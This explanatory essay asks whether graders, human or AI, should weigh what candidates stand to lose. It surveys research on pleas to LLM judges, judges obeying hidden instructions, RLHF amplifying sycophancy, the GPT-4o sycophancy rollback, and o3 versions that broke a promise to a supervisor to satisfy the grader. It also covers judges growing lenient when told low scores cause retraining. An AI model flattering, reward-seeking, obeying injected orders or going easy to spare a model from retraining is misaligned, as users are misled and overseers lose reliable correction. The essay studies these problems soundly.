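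The board could cut the bonus to 3.1 marks, but students in real hardship would then lose marks because of the false claims. If the pass mark is 65, a student in real hardship who scored 61 should have passed with 66 but now fails with 64.1. Another student who scored 62 and invented a hardship passes with 65.1. If nearly everybody claims hardship, the board learns almost nothing from the claims, and only the few students honest enough not to claim it lose out.

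Few of these students need to lie outright, because a student can call the loss of a scholarship serious whether it pays for a whole degree or a term's textbooks. Parties can also gain by playing the stakes down, as the Dutch tax authority did when it assured judges that families could afford their repayments.

### Why it helps to discount claims

A smaller bonus also tempts fewer people to make false claims. Suppose each mark of bonus leads another 12% of the students without hardship to claim it, which gives the 60% at 5 marks. The table compares four bonuses. Its last column shows the squared difference between the bonus each student gets and the one they deserve, averaged over all students. Squaring makes large errors count for more.

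| Bonus for claiming hardship | Share of other students who claim it | Share of claims that are true | Bonus the claims justify | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 62.5% | 3.1 | 7.5 |
| 3.5 | 42% | 70% | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| 3.2 | 38% | 72% | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 5 | 12.5 |

If the board keeps adjusting the bonus to suit the latest batch of claims, the bonus will settle at about 3.5 marks. The board would do slightly better to announce a bonus of 3.2 marks and keep it fixed.

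Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, prove a similar result for data that people can shift by degrees, such as a test score. In their model, a decider wants to know a trait η, such as how well prepared a student is for college. People also differ in γ, their ability to game the measure, perhaps because some can afford coaching. The decider sees only

x = η + mβγ

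where β is the weight that the decider gives to x, and m is how easily people can manipulate it. The decider multiplies x by β, adds a constant, and wants the result to be as close as possible to η. With a weight of zero, nobody bothers to game the measure, so x shows the trait perfectly, but the decider makes no use of it. As the weight rises, x depends more on coaching and less on preparation.

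In Frankel and Kartik's numerical example, m is 1, and the trait and the gaming ability vary equally and are unrelated. A naive decider who expects nobody to react gives the data a weight of 1. By their formula, this is no more accurate than ignoring the data. A decider who keeps adjusting to people's behaviour settles at a weight of 0.68, but the best weight is 0.59.

At 0.68 the decider is already making the best use of the data as it stands, so a slightly lower weight does almost no harm, and it improves the data by reducing gaming. But sticking to the lower weight is hard. Once people have responded to a weight of 0.59, the best weight for their data would be 0.74, and if they expect the decider to switch to it, they will go back to gaming. In this example, sticking to 0.59 gives only about 9% less squared error than 0.68. Most of the improvement over the naive weight comes from allowing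 for gaming at all.

An AI grader that decides case by case how much allowance each plea deserves has the same problem as the decider who can't stick to a policy. A board could commit itself by publishing a fixed allowance and having a separate program apply it.

This is a good argument for giving claims less weight than they seem to deserve, but not for ignoring them. In Frankel and Kartik's model the best weight is always above zero, and it approaches zero only as manipulation becomes easier without limit. An unsupported sentence on an exam script may be close to that limit, since it takes no effort to write. Frankel and Kartik also note that m can stand for how much everyone has at stake. Unless people with more of the trait tend to be worse at gaming, the best weight falls as m rises. So the more students in general stand to lose, the less the board should rely on what they write about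 their stakes.

The model covers only rules that multiply the data by a fixed weight, and the loss of information comes from differences in how much people game. If every student exaggerated by the same amount, the board could subtract that amount. The model also assumes that the decider is right to care about the trait. If a scholarship should have no effect on a mark, even an honest claim about it deserves no weight.

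Giving less weight to an easily gamed feature can be useful even when it doesn't discourage gaming. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) shows that people then compete harder on the features that matter, where the strongest candidates have an advantage. If a hardship claim earned fewer marks, students would have more reason to work on their writing.

### Do pleas work on AI graders?

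Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, had GPT-4o write wrong solutions to problems from six maths benchmarks. They then asked 14 models to score each solution from 0 to 5, with and without one of seven kinds of appeal added to it. An appeal doesn't make a solution any less wrong, so any rise in the score is a mistake.

Pity was the weakest appeal on the four judges the paper discusses in most detail. It raised the average score in 7 of the 24 combinations of judge and benchmark, by an average of 0.89%. Across all 24, scores fell by about 1%. One large model, Qwen2.5-72B, gave lower scores to solutions that appealed to pity on all six benchmarks. Pity worked more often on the other ten judges, raising scores in slightly more than half of their 60 combinations. It raised the scores given by two small Llama models on every benchmark.

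These pleas described effort and difficult circumstances, not what the author stood to lose, so they test the effect of sympathy rather than of stakes. They also included an admission that the solution might have faults, which a grader could reasonably take as a warning.

Other appeals worked much better on the same four judges. Telling the judge that it had approved similar work before, an appeal to consistency, raised scores in 22 of the 24 combinations, by an average of 3.55% in those 22. Asking the judge to repay the author's effort with a fair hearing, an appeal to reciprocity, raised scores in 23, by an average of 2.34%. If these percentages applied to the student with 64 marks, the appeal to consistency would earn a pass, but the appeal to pity wouldn't. Unlike the appeal to pity, both of these appeals gave the judge a false reason to think the solution was correct, because they also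 vouched for its reasoning.

Hwang and colleagues told one judge, on one benchmark, to ignore attempts at persuasion. This weakened the appeals to consistency and pity, but not the appeals to reciprocity or to the judge's identity as a logical model. Asking the judge to reason before scoring tended to increase the bias, because the persuasive language often ended up in its reasoning.

The newest of the 14 judges came out in April 2025, and later experiments with explicit hardship are more reassuring. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, nine cases about grade appeals, loans and emergency triage. Written rules settled every case. In one, a homeowner with a credit score of 672 wants to refinance a mortgage, but the rules require 680. Some prompts added a vivid story of hardship, while others added a passage of similar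 length on an irrelevant subject, such as a botanical garden.

The hardship stories changed the rate of favourable decisions by −0.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.4). The models had instructions to disregard such stories, but the effect was still only 1.0 points without those instructions. In the hardest version, Chun and Elkins removed the rules against personal stories and placed the story among the facts of the case. The rate of favourable decisions then rose by 2.4 points (95% confidence interval −1.1 to 5.8), so a moderate effect remains possible in that version.

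A score of 672 clearly fails a rule that requires 680, so there is no doubt for sympathy to resolve. Essay marking involves many less certain judgments. Chun and Elkins also wrote three cases with vaguer rules, including an academic one that depended on whether a student had made "substantial progress". The stories raised approvals in that case by 8.2 points (interval −1.5 to 17.9). One striking result out of three could easily be chance, but this case is the most like essay marking of all the cases they wrote. In five further cases about immigration, the stories raised favourable decisions by 0.8 points overall but by 6.1 points for a small Llama model.

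Pleas can also make things worse for the person making them. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without an emotional statement from the defendant. Most models kept about 70% to 80% of their verdicts, and 15 of the 20 became harsher on average. Gemini 3 Flash was the most easily softened, with 15% of its verdicts becoming milder and 5% harsher. For Claude Opus 4.6, 8% became milder and 14% harsher. GPT-4o also became more inclined to uphold convictions when Posner and Saran told it to consider sympathy. But Wu's defendants also gave explanations such as self-defence, and some made admissions, which a juror can fairly treat as evidence, so emotion doesn't explain all of the changes.

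A plea may be worth making even if pleas fail on average, because a party can look for one that works. Some lawyers already rehearse their cases on simulated juries, according to Wu. A defendant with access to the same model as the court could write 50 statements, test each one many times and submit the one that did best. Defendants can't rehearse on a human judge in this way. But when Chun and Elkins ran a small pilot of stronger stories that another AI model had written to sway the decision, the stories raised favourable decisions by only 0.6 points, with an interval from −3.6 to 4.8 points.

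Students already have good reason to argue with AI graders. *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (Aytutuldu, Yol and Akgul, 2025) describes a programming course at a Turkish university where students could contest marks from an AI system. A language model reviewed each appeal together with the question, the rubric, the student's answer and the original evaluation. Of 185 appeals, 74% led to a different grade. Many of these changes may have corrected real mistakes, so the figure doesn't show how far the students' arguments swayed the model.

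### Checking claims and making them costly

Someone who wants the stakes to count can reply that the board should check them. A scholarship fund can confirm in a one-line email that a student has an award and will lose it by failing. The board would need to ask only about students with scores from 60 to 64, for whom the 5 marks could change the result. Frankel and Kartik's result supports this, since it implies that deciders should give more weight to data that is hard to fake. Their example is a credit score that gives relatively more weight to the length of a person's credit history than to how much of their available credit they currently use.

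The grade appeals in Chun and Elkins's experiment already require this kind of proof. A system log of a technical failure at the deadline is enough, but a roommate's letter isn't. But proof helps only if the grader responds to it. When Chun and Elkins changed the facts so that the correct decision changed too, the models decided correctly 82% of the time overall. They were almost perfect in four of the loan and triage cases, but in two of the grade appeals they were right only about half the time. Such a grader might resist an invented hardship but also reject an appeal from a student who had the right documents.

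In a dispute, the opponent will often check some of what a party says about the stakes. For example, a landlord may know that a tenant who claims to fear homelessness owns another flat. In an exam, there is no opponent to check a student's claim about what they stand to lose.

Checking whether the stakes are real doesn't help when a party has created them on purpose. A developer that expects a strict safety test could sell its model to 200 hospitals before the test, so that withdrawing the model would disrupt patients' care.

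The board could also make claims harder to make, provided that they are easier for people who tell the truth. Frankel and Kartik point out that when people with more of a trait can signal it more easily, the signal can reveal exactly how much of it each person has. The decider then gains nothing by discounting the signal. An award letter comes close to this, because a scholarship holder can download one and anybody else would have to forge it. A fee for making a claim would do the opposite, since it would deter the students with the least money. Even paperwork is harder for some honest people, such as a tenant who speaks little English.

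Penalties can replace some of the checking. Suppose the board checks one claim in five, and a student caught lying suffers a penalty as bad as losing 20 marks. A false claim then gains the student 5 marks four times out of five and brings the penalty the fifth time, so on average the student gains nothing by lying. The penalty should be something other than lost marks, such as a ban from the next exam session, so that the mark still describes the student's work. The board would also have to avoid punishing honest students who had lost their documents.

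Some remedies don't require parties to say what they stand to lose. If the board offers a resit to every student who fails narrowly, those about to lose a scholarship have a strong reason to take it, while many with little to lose will decide it isn't worth another month of revision. The students sort themselves by what is at stake, and inventing a hardship gains them nothing. This works best if the resit requires effort rather than a high fee, which would again keep away some of the people who need it most.

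### Gaming the merits instead

A judge that ignores the stakes can still be manipulated. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, AI judges tend to favour long answers, obey instructions hidden in the work they are grading, and reward answers optimised to suit their preferences. A student can pad an essay without mentioning a scholarship, and a model in training can learn to please its grader without anyone intending it. Chun and Elkins found that seven of their eight models obeyed a one-line order to approve a case regardless of the rules. That order changed decisions by 51 percentage points, about 85 times as much as the strongest hardship stories did.

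Much of what a judge knows about the merits of a legal dispute comes from the parties' arguments, so the side with the weaker case may win if it has the better advocate. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) presents a test for this using 15 appeals that had divided the judges in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. AI advocates of differing quality argue each side, and the researchers measure how much the AI judge's decision depends on who made the argument. Suttle and Lillis want some of that influence to remain, because a judge whom no argument could move wouldn't be giving the parties a real hearing.

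The possibility of gaming the merits is a weak reason to let the stakes count too. A judge has to hear arguments about the merits and accept some risk of being misled, but an exam board can avoid the risk from hardship claims by removing them before the grader reads the script. Leaving them in would give candidates one more thing to exaggerate without making padding their answers any less effective. If a court has to weigh hardship in an eviction case, it needs evidence about the hardship from both sides.

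Trying to impress a judge on the merits can also do some good. A student who hears that markers reward clear structure may learn to write more clearly. Frankel and Kartik accept that a decider who wants to encourage effort may give a measure more weight than accuracy alone would justify. Padding an essay or practising how to describe hardship has no such benefit. *SoK* recommends that graders check each legal answer against criteria stated in advance. An exam board that did this could ask which criterion had earned the student a 65th mark, and neither the essay's length nor the scholarship would be an acceptable answer.

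## Whose consequences should a reward model count?

If an examiner gives an essay 0.2 marks too many, the error stays at 0.2 marks, but the same error by a reward model can grow during training. The model being trained learns to write more answers like the ones that scored well, and the reward model overscores those too. Court rulings also influence how people behave later, but they don't directly change the defendant the way training changes a model.

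### How 0.2 points add up

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a business plan. One answer lists the plan's strengths and weaknesses. Another gives the same list and adds that the user has a rare gift for business. Both deserve 7 out of 10, but the reward model gives the flattering one 7.2. The chatbot flatters in 10% of its answers. The trainer uses best-of-N sampling, which here means having the chatbot write 16 answers and keeping the one with the highest score. If the answers are otherwise equally good, a flattering one wins whenever the 16 include at least one, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. A bonus of 0.02 points would have the same effect, because it only has to break ties.

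Real answers differ in merit, which weakens the effect. If the standard deviation is 0.5 points, a better plain answer will often beat a flattering one, and flattering answers win only about 18% of the time. But suppose the trainer repeats the process, and after each round the chatbot learns to flatter as often as the winning answers did. If merit keeps varying as much as before, the share of flattering answers reaches roughly 30% after the second round, 46% after the third and 78% after the fifth, instead of staying at 10% as it would without the bonus.

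Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general rule for this. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on scores learned from people's choices between answers.) Best-of-N changes how often a behaviour occurs by

N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where g is 1 for an answer that shows the behaviour and 0 for one that doesn't, and U is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than this one. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when both quantities tend to be high together. With 16 samples, an answer at the 99th percentile has a U^15 of 0.86, while a median answer has 0.00003. Flattery therefore spreads if flattering answers are overrepresented among the very highest scorers, and becomes rarer if they are underrepresented there.

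Shapira and colleagues also measured how often reward models favour the wrong answer. They took questions in which the user suggested or defended a mistake, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Best-of-N made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others, so whether strong selection helps or harms depends on the grader. Strong selection can also find mistakes that nobody expected. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an optimiser that deleted an AI judge's whole rubric because the resulting default ratings were slightly closer to the human ones.

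A developer who wants a reward model to consider consequences has to choose which ones. The compliment about the business plan may please the user today but lead them to lose their savings next year. The score the reward model gives that compliment will also change how the chatbot behaves.

### What pleases the user now

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

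In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

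The ratings contained useful information, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and because it made several changes at once, nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But its other evaluations, none of which tested for sycophancy, looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI released the model because of those users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong. A model trained to earn thumbs-up will do well in a trial that counts them, whether or not its advice is good.

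Researchers already had evidence that people's ratings reward agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 15,000 pairs of answers from which people had picked the more helpful one. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors, although no feature changed an answer's chance of being picked by more than about 6 percentage points. People also tended to pick truthful answers, which may be why training on their preferences had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues selected answers using the preference model behind Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy became rarer.

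They also found sycophancy in a task close to marking. Five AI assistants gave more positive feedback on maths solutions, arguments and poems when users said they liked or had written the work, and more negative feedback when users said they disliked it.

Newer evidence complicates the idea that people simply prefer flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared preferred and rejected answers in three datasets. In the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. Much of the preference for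 agreement appeared where the user was right, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that agreeing in those cases isn't sycophantic.

But when users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Whether ratings reward unwarranted agreement seems to depend on who the developer asks and how. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because people may prefer answers that share their mistakes.

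Replacing people with an AI grader doesn't necessarily solve this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 attractive values they thought likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had Claude Opus write a grading rubric for each. The rubric for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small Llama model on each rubric, and another on a rubric that favoured the opposite value. After 10 training steps, the models trained on the attractive values showed 0.3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than those trained on the opposites. After 1,000 steps the gap was still modest, at 3 points (39.9% against 36.9%), and 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions.

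Removing obvious flattery from the training data may not be enough either. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a model that became more sycophantic even though only 5.9% of the preferred answers in its training data, and 6.4% of the rejected ones, agreed with the user. Many examples seem to have each contributed a little to the effect.

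Still, developers can evidently reduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models from several companies and found rates of inappropriate agreement ranging from 0.2% to 48%. Placing a short profile of the user before the question raised the rate in every model, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini.

### What happens to the user later

People can like an answer that leaves them worse off. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models approved of users' actions much more often than people did. According to The Decoder, people approved 39% of the time, and the models' rates were 38 to 55 percentage points higher. Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants, some of whom discussed real conflicts. A single conversation with a sycophantic model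 made participants surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet, according to the study's 2025 preprint, they rated its answers higher and trusted it more. A reward based on those ratings would have favoured the sycophantic model.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried rewarding what happens later instead. In their main task, a chatbot helps a customer choose between three products, using a table of features and prices that the customer can't see. Suppose the customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three has it. If the chatbot claims that one does, the customer will be happy until the television arrives and turns out not to have it.

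Usually, a rater compares two training conversations as soon as they end. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, or RLHS, the rater first sees what the customer bought and whether it met the customer's needs. Liang and colleagues used a larger language model to play the customer and the rater and to simulate the outcome. They collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task. They scored the customer's real benefit as −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, with higher scores the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one.

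With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit fell below zero. One chatbot trained this way told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. With hindsight, satisfaction and benefit rose together. Liang and colleagues then tried chatbots of both kinds on 200 people:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
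| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning how the purchase turned out | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The ratings given right after the conversation were almost identical, so a developer who looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot.

Hindsight helps because a rater who judges immediately has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and that prediction depends on what the chatbot said. A lie makes the prediction more optimistic and so raises the reward. In RLHS, the lie may still persuade the customer to buy the television, but it can't change the television's resolution, which the rater learns before judging.

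This makes the reward depend on the consequences of the chatbot's answer, such as a person owning the wrong television. A marker who adds a mark to save a scholarship is instead responding to a consequence of the mark itself. The chatbot's job is to help people buy suitable televisions, so how the purchase turns out is part of the answer's merits, as a wrong dose would be in a medical summary. The rater can take full account of the purchase's outcome and still ignore how the score will affect the chatbot.

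Simulations can be wrong, but Liang and colleagues argue that the errors don't depend on what the chatbot says, so the chatbot gains nothing by trying to distort the simulation. This deals with distortion, but training can still exploit errors that were there from the start. If the simulator predicts that nearly all new restaurants succeed, a chatbot that encourages everybody to open one will score well, and best-of-N will select those answers just as it selected the flattering ones. The simulator had little room for error in the shopping task because the table showed which televisions had 8K resolution, but no such table exists for whether somebody should leave a job or a marriage. Liang and colleagues accept that complicated situations with many stages will need simulations that adapt to them.

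A chatbot can also learn to exploit what the simulation leaves out. In the study with 200 people, participants who bought nothing received no further information, so a chatbot rewarded by ratings like theirs could avoid bad reviews by talking customers out of good purchases. It could also favour advice that goes wrong only after the simulation ends. Asking real users weeks later would avoid the simulator's mistakes but would be slow. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

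Even with perfect hindsight, a rating reflects only how things turned out for the person who gives it. A user who never apologised to a friend may look back and be completely satisfied with the chatbot's advice, and nobody will ask the friend. If a developer wants other people's welfare to count, the grading criteria have to include it.

### What the score does to the model

A low score also affects the model that wrote the answer, because training will change that model. In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, AI judges became slightly more lenient on average when told that low scores would lead to retraining. Such leniency would defeat the purpose of a reward model, because the developer gives a low score to a false claim about a television in order to change the model that made it.

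A high score would also change the model, by making the false claim more likely next time. But if the reward model were equally generous to every answer, the generosity might have no effect. In the training method that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used, the trainer subtracts the average score of all the answers to the same prompt, so an extra point for each of them cancels out, and leniency has an effect only when it favours some answers over others.

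Developers do have good reason to think about what their scores will teach. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement with false beliefs more common:

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀)

Here β measures how strongly training pushes the model towards high scores, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(β × score) for agreeing and correcting answers. If m₁ is no larger than m₀, no penalty is needed. For the flattery in the business plan example, the formula gives a penalty of 0.2 for any β, which cancels the bonus. The developer sets the penalty for a whole class of answers, separately from scoring each one. The penalty depends on detecting agreement reliably, and a model under training may find forms of agreement that the detector misses.

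Experiments on OpenAI's o3 model suggest why a grader shouldn't make such allowances case by case. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether training had taught the model to side with whoever grades it. They used versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They further trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. They trained another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Any difference in how the two copies then behaved would show whose wishes counted for more.

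In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could then complete a coding task only by breaking the promise. A version from late in training broke it 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader wanted the task finished, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader wanted honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend for trivial matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader on average, though the increase was uncertain on some tasks, while the balance between users, OpenAI's leaders and European law changed little. OpenAI never released these versions, so the 87% figure is weak evidence of how often the finished o3 would break a promise.

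A model that follows its grader this closely is likely to learn whatever the grader overrates. If a reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned a fear of being retrained, training would produce more such answers, just as it produced more flattery. The 9% is also less reassuring than it looks, because a model that keeps promises when it thinks the grader rewards honesty may stop when it thinks nobody is grading.

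A minority of philosophers and AI researchers think that AI systems may have interests of their own, now or soon. If a model could suffer, or had lasting goals that mattered to it, then training that replaced those goals might wrong it. People who hold this view can argue that even a small chance that models have interests deserves some weight, given how many copies of a model developers train and run.

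Critics reply that there is no good evidence that language models feel anything, and that a model that writes about fearing retraining may be reproducing what people have written about fear. They also worry that sympathy for models would make developers slower to correct dangerous ones. The o3 experiments don't help settle the dispute. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking by how a model's behaviour responds to its beliefs about the grader. Their definition covers both a model that pursues high scores as an end in itself and one that pursues them to avoid being modified, and neither behaviour shows that the model has experiences.

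Even if the minority is right, a higher score would be an odd way to help the model. Nobody knows whether retraining is more like losing one's memory or like learning from a mistake, and the generous score would change the model anyway. It would also harm users, whose interests nobody disputes. A developer who takes the possibility seriously could keep a copy of the earlier version instead of deleting it, which would take some storage space but wouldn't lead customers to buy the wrong television.
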